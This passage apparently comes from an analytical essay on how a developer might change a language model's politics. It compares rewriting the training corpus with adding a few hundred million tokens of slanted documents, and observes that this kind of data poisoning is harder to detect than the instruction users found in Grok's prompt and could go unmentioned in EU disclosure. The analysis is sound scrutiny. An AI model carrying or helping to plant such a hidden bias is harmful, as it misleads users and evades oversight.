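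The estimates assume that Grok costs no more to run than the model behind REWIRE, but it probably does. A more expensive model wouldn't change the ratio between the first two methods, though. Rewriting everything takes 20,000 times as much text as adding 500 million tokens, the amount that improved a small model's behavior in the pretraining experiments.

Rewriting the corpus is therefore a strange choice for a developer who mainly wants to change a model's politics. Adding a modest number of documents, then reinforcing the same views in post-training, would probably achieve most of the effect, and the developer could try again within days if it went wrong. Rewriting makes more sense for correcting large numbers of small errors, because a separate set of documents for each error would require far too much text.

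Changes to training data are harder to detect than changes to the prompt. Users soon found the instruction in Grok's prompt protecting Musk and Trump. Training on a few hundred million tokens of slanted documents would leave no such instruction to find, and a company could complete the EU's disclosure form without revealing the documents.
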